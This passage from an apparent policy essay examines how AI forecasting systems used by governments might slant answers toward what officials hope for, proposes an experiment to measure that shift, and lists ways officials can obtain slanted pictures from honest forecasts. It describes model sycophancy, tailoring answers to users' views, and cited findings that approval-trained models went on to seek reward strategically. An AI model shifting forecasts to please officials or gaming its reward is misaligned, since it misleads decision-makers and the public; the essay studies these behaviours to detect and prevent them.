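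A model may also never have practiced ignoring an official's hopes. In the training example about Russia and Ukraine, the prompt contained news summaries and resolution criteria, but no mention of an official who wanted a particular answer. Reinforcement learning can discourage deference only if the model has chances to defer during training. A model might learn to forecast such questions very well and still change its answer when a user says which answer they hope for.

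Chatbots do respond to users' views outside forecasting. Ye and colleagues reviewed research in which some models tailored policy recommendations to a user's stated politics, and some changed their responses because of a leading question, even when the user didn't argue. An official who asks a state analytic system "Why is the ceasefire likely to last?" may therefore influence its answer much as if they had said they hoped it would last.

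Wei and colleagues (2023) reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples. But Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) found that models represent agreement and praise separately, and that researchers can increase or reduce one without the other. A developer could therefore stop a system from flattering ministers without making it more willing to contradict them. Denison and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to seek approval in simple interactions could go on to seek reward in more strategic ways, and that standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent this.

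Some indirect evidence suggests that outcome training could help. *Curating the Future*, a conference version of the work by Chandak and colleagues, reports that training on resolved events made a model's predictions more accurate, better calibrated and more consistent. A more consistent model should depend less on how an official phrases a question. But none of these three measures shows how far a forecast moves when an official says which answer would be welcome.

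### An experiment that would measure the shift

Researchers could measure this directly by training three copies of one model on the same questions and evidence, rewarding one for matching verified outcomes, one for readers' ratings and one for both. The copies would differ only in their reward, whereas the GPT-4o update changed more than the reward.

Each copy and the original model would then forecast a new set of questions several times, with the same evidence but a different note from an official each time. One note would say the official hopes the ceasefire holds, another that the official hopes it fails, and a third would express no preference. The notes would give no reasons and make clear that the official has no special information, so an honest system's forecasts should hardly change.

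Under the mixed-reward formula, a weight of 0.25 on approval should move a forecast a fifth of the way from the probability the evidence supports to the one the official wants. Training may not produce exactly that compromise, so the shift measured in a test could be larger or smaller.

Testing requires no outcomes, because the experiment compares each system's forecasts when given a hopeful note with its own forecasts when given a neutral one. If repeated forecasts on one question have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between a hopeful-note forecast and a neutral-note forecast has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the average difference over 32 questions has a standard error of 2.5 points. A ten-point shift would then be four standard errors from zero, provided the shift is about the same on every question. Detecting the same slant at two standard errors by comparing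 Brier scores took about 340 resolved questions.

A second round could test whether the system gives an official's opinion the right weight. The official would state an opinion and the system would see that official's past record, from which the researchers could calculate how far the system should adjust its answer. Ignoring a well-informed official or following an ill-informed one would count as an error. The researchers should also run longer conversations in which the official keeps objecting, since a system that resists one objection may still give in after ten.

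Researchers should test the reports' prose separately from the probabilities. They could delete every number and ask people who hadn't seen the notes to estimate the chance of peace from the text alone. If their average estimate rose from 35% with a neutral note to 55% with a hopeful one, while the deleted forecast stayed at 30%, the system would be slanting the text without changing the forecast. The test would need many readers because people often disagree about what a report implies.

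### Ways around an honest number

Even if notes from officials never change the system's probabilities, officials could still get a slanted picture, for example through the questions they ask. A minister who backs a ceasefire could ask whether the two presidents will meet and whether prisoner exchanges will continue, but never whether either army is rebuilding its forward bases. Every answer could be honest and score well. To prevent this, people outside the policy office could write a standing list of questions and send the answers to every reader, whatever else the minister asks.

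An official can also get the answer they want by choosing the assumptions behind a question. Frankel describes how US politicians passed tax cuts with expiration dates while openly intending to extend them. The Congressional Budget Office, the legislature's nonpartisan forecaster, then had to assume in its baseline forecast that the cuts would expire, so even an honest forecast showed them costing less revenue than they would if extended.

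Suppose a ceasefire has a 70% chance of holding if both armies withdraw on schedule and a 17% chance if they don't, and there is a 25% chance that they will. An official who asks only about the first case will get an accurate answer of 70%, even though the overall chance of the ceasefire holding is about 30%. The report should therefore state the probability of the premise beside any forecast that depends on it.

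Officials can also push a forecast toward the conclusion they prefer by choosing how its terms are defined. If a ceasefire "holds" as long as no clash kills more than 25 people in a day, its chance of holding might be 30%. If the limit is 250, the chance might be 60%. Both forecasts could be well calibrated, and a summary could describe either as the chance that the ceasefire will hold. If officials also decide whether the ceasefire held, they can influence the result after the event too.

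The text around a numerical forecast can mislead even if the forecasting question is fair. Cheng and colleagues measured the tone of debt reports with FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, which classified each summary as positive, neutral or negative. An agency could adapt this method to check whether its reports sound more hopeful than their forecasts justify, especially on policies that ministers have promoted. This would catch only some slant, because a report can leave out the best evidence for a collapse and still keep a neutral tone.

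Officials can quote forecasts selectively even if the system does nothing to favor their views. A language model's forecasts vary from draft to draft. If they average 30% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest of ten drafts will average about 42%. An official who wants a high forecast can gain about 12 points by asking ten times and quoting the highest answer, without anyone altering a forecast. An agency can prevent this by fixing the number of drafts in advance, publishing only their median and logging every request.

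Choosing among systems has a similar effect. Suppose an agency licenses five systems that are about equally accurate, but whose forecasts lean in different directions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The most hopeful will lean about 6 points toward peace on average, which worsens its expected Brier score by less than 0.004. An accuracy test is unlikely to rule it out, so officials who picked it could legitimately say that they chose among systems with equally good records.

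In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition can also reduce slant, because independent sources help readers discover the truth. That should hold if legislators and other ministries see all five forecasts. If one office sees all five and forwards only its favorite, competition gives that office more answers to choose from.

### Pressure outside the score

Officials can also pressure the people who run an analytic service. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He asserted in the proclamation that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. In a memorandum of 7 April, the National Intelligence Council judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly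 disagreed.

The New York Times later reported that Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to then Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for the analysis to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The main conclusion did not change, and the memorandum became public in early May. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office described the dismissals as part of an effort to end the politicization of intelligence.

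The reported request for a rewrite, followed by the removal of the Council's leaders, would give any successor a reason to be careful, though the timing doesn't prove that the memorandum caused the dismissals. A good forecasting record would probably not have settled the dispute, because the judgment concerned a hidden relationship between a government and a gang, and neither side could wait for a dated event to show who was right. Collins could have pointed to the Council's accuracy on other questions, but the protection that Tetlock and Mellers describe depends on politicians agreeing beforehand that such a record counts.

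The managers of an AI system could face the same pressure. They write its instructions, choose the documents it can search and decide which of its reports to release. A manager who feared dismissal could tell the system to avoid a disputed subject, or hold its reports on that subject in review indefinitely. Neither step would worsen the system's average Brier score, because there would be no published forecast to grade.
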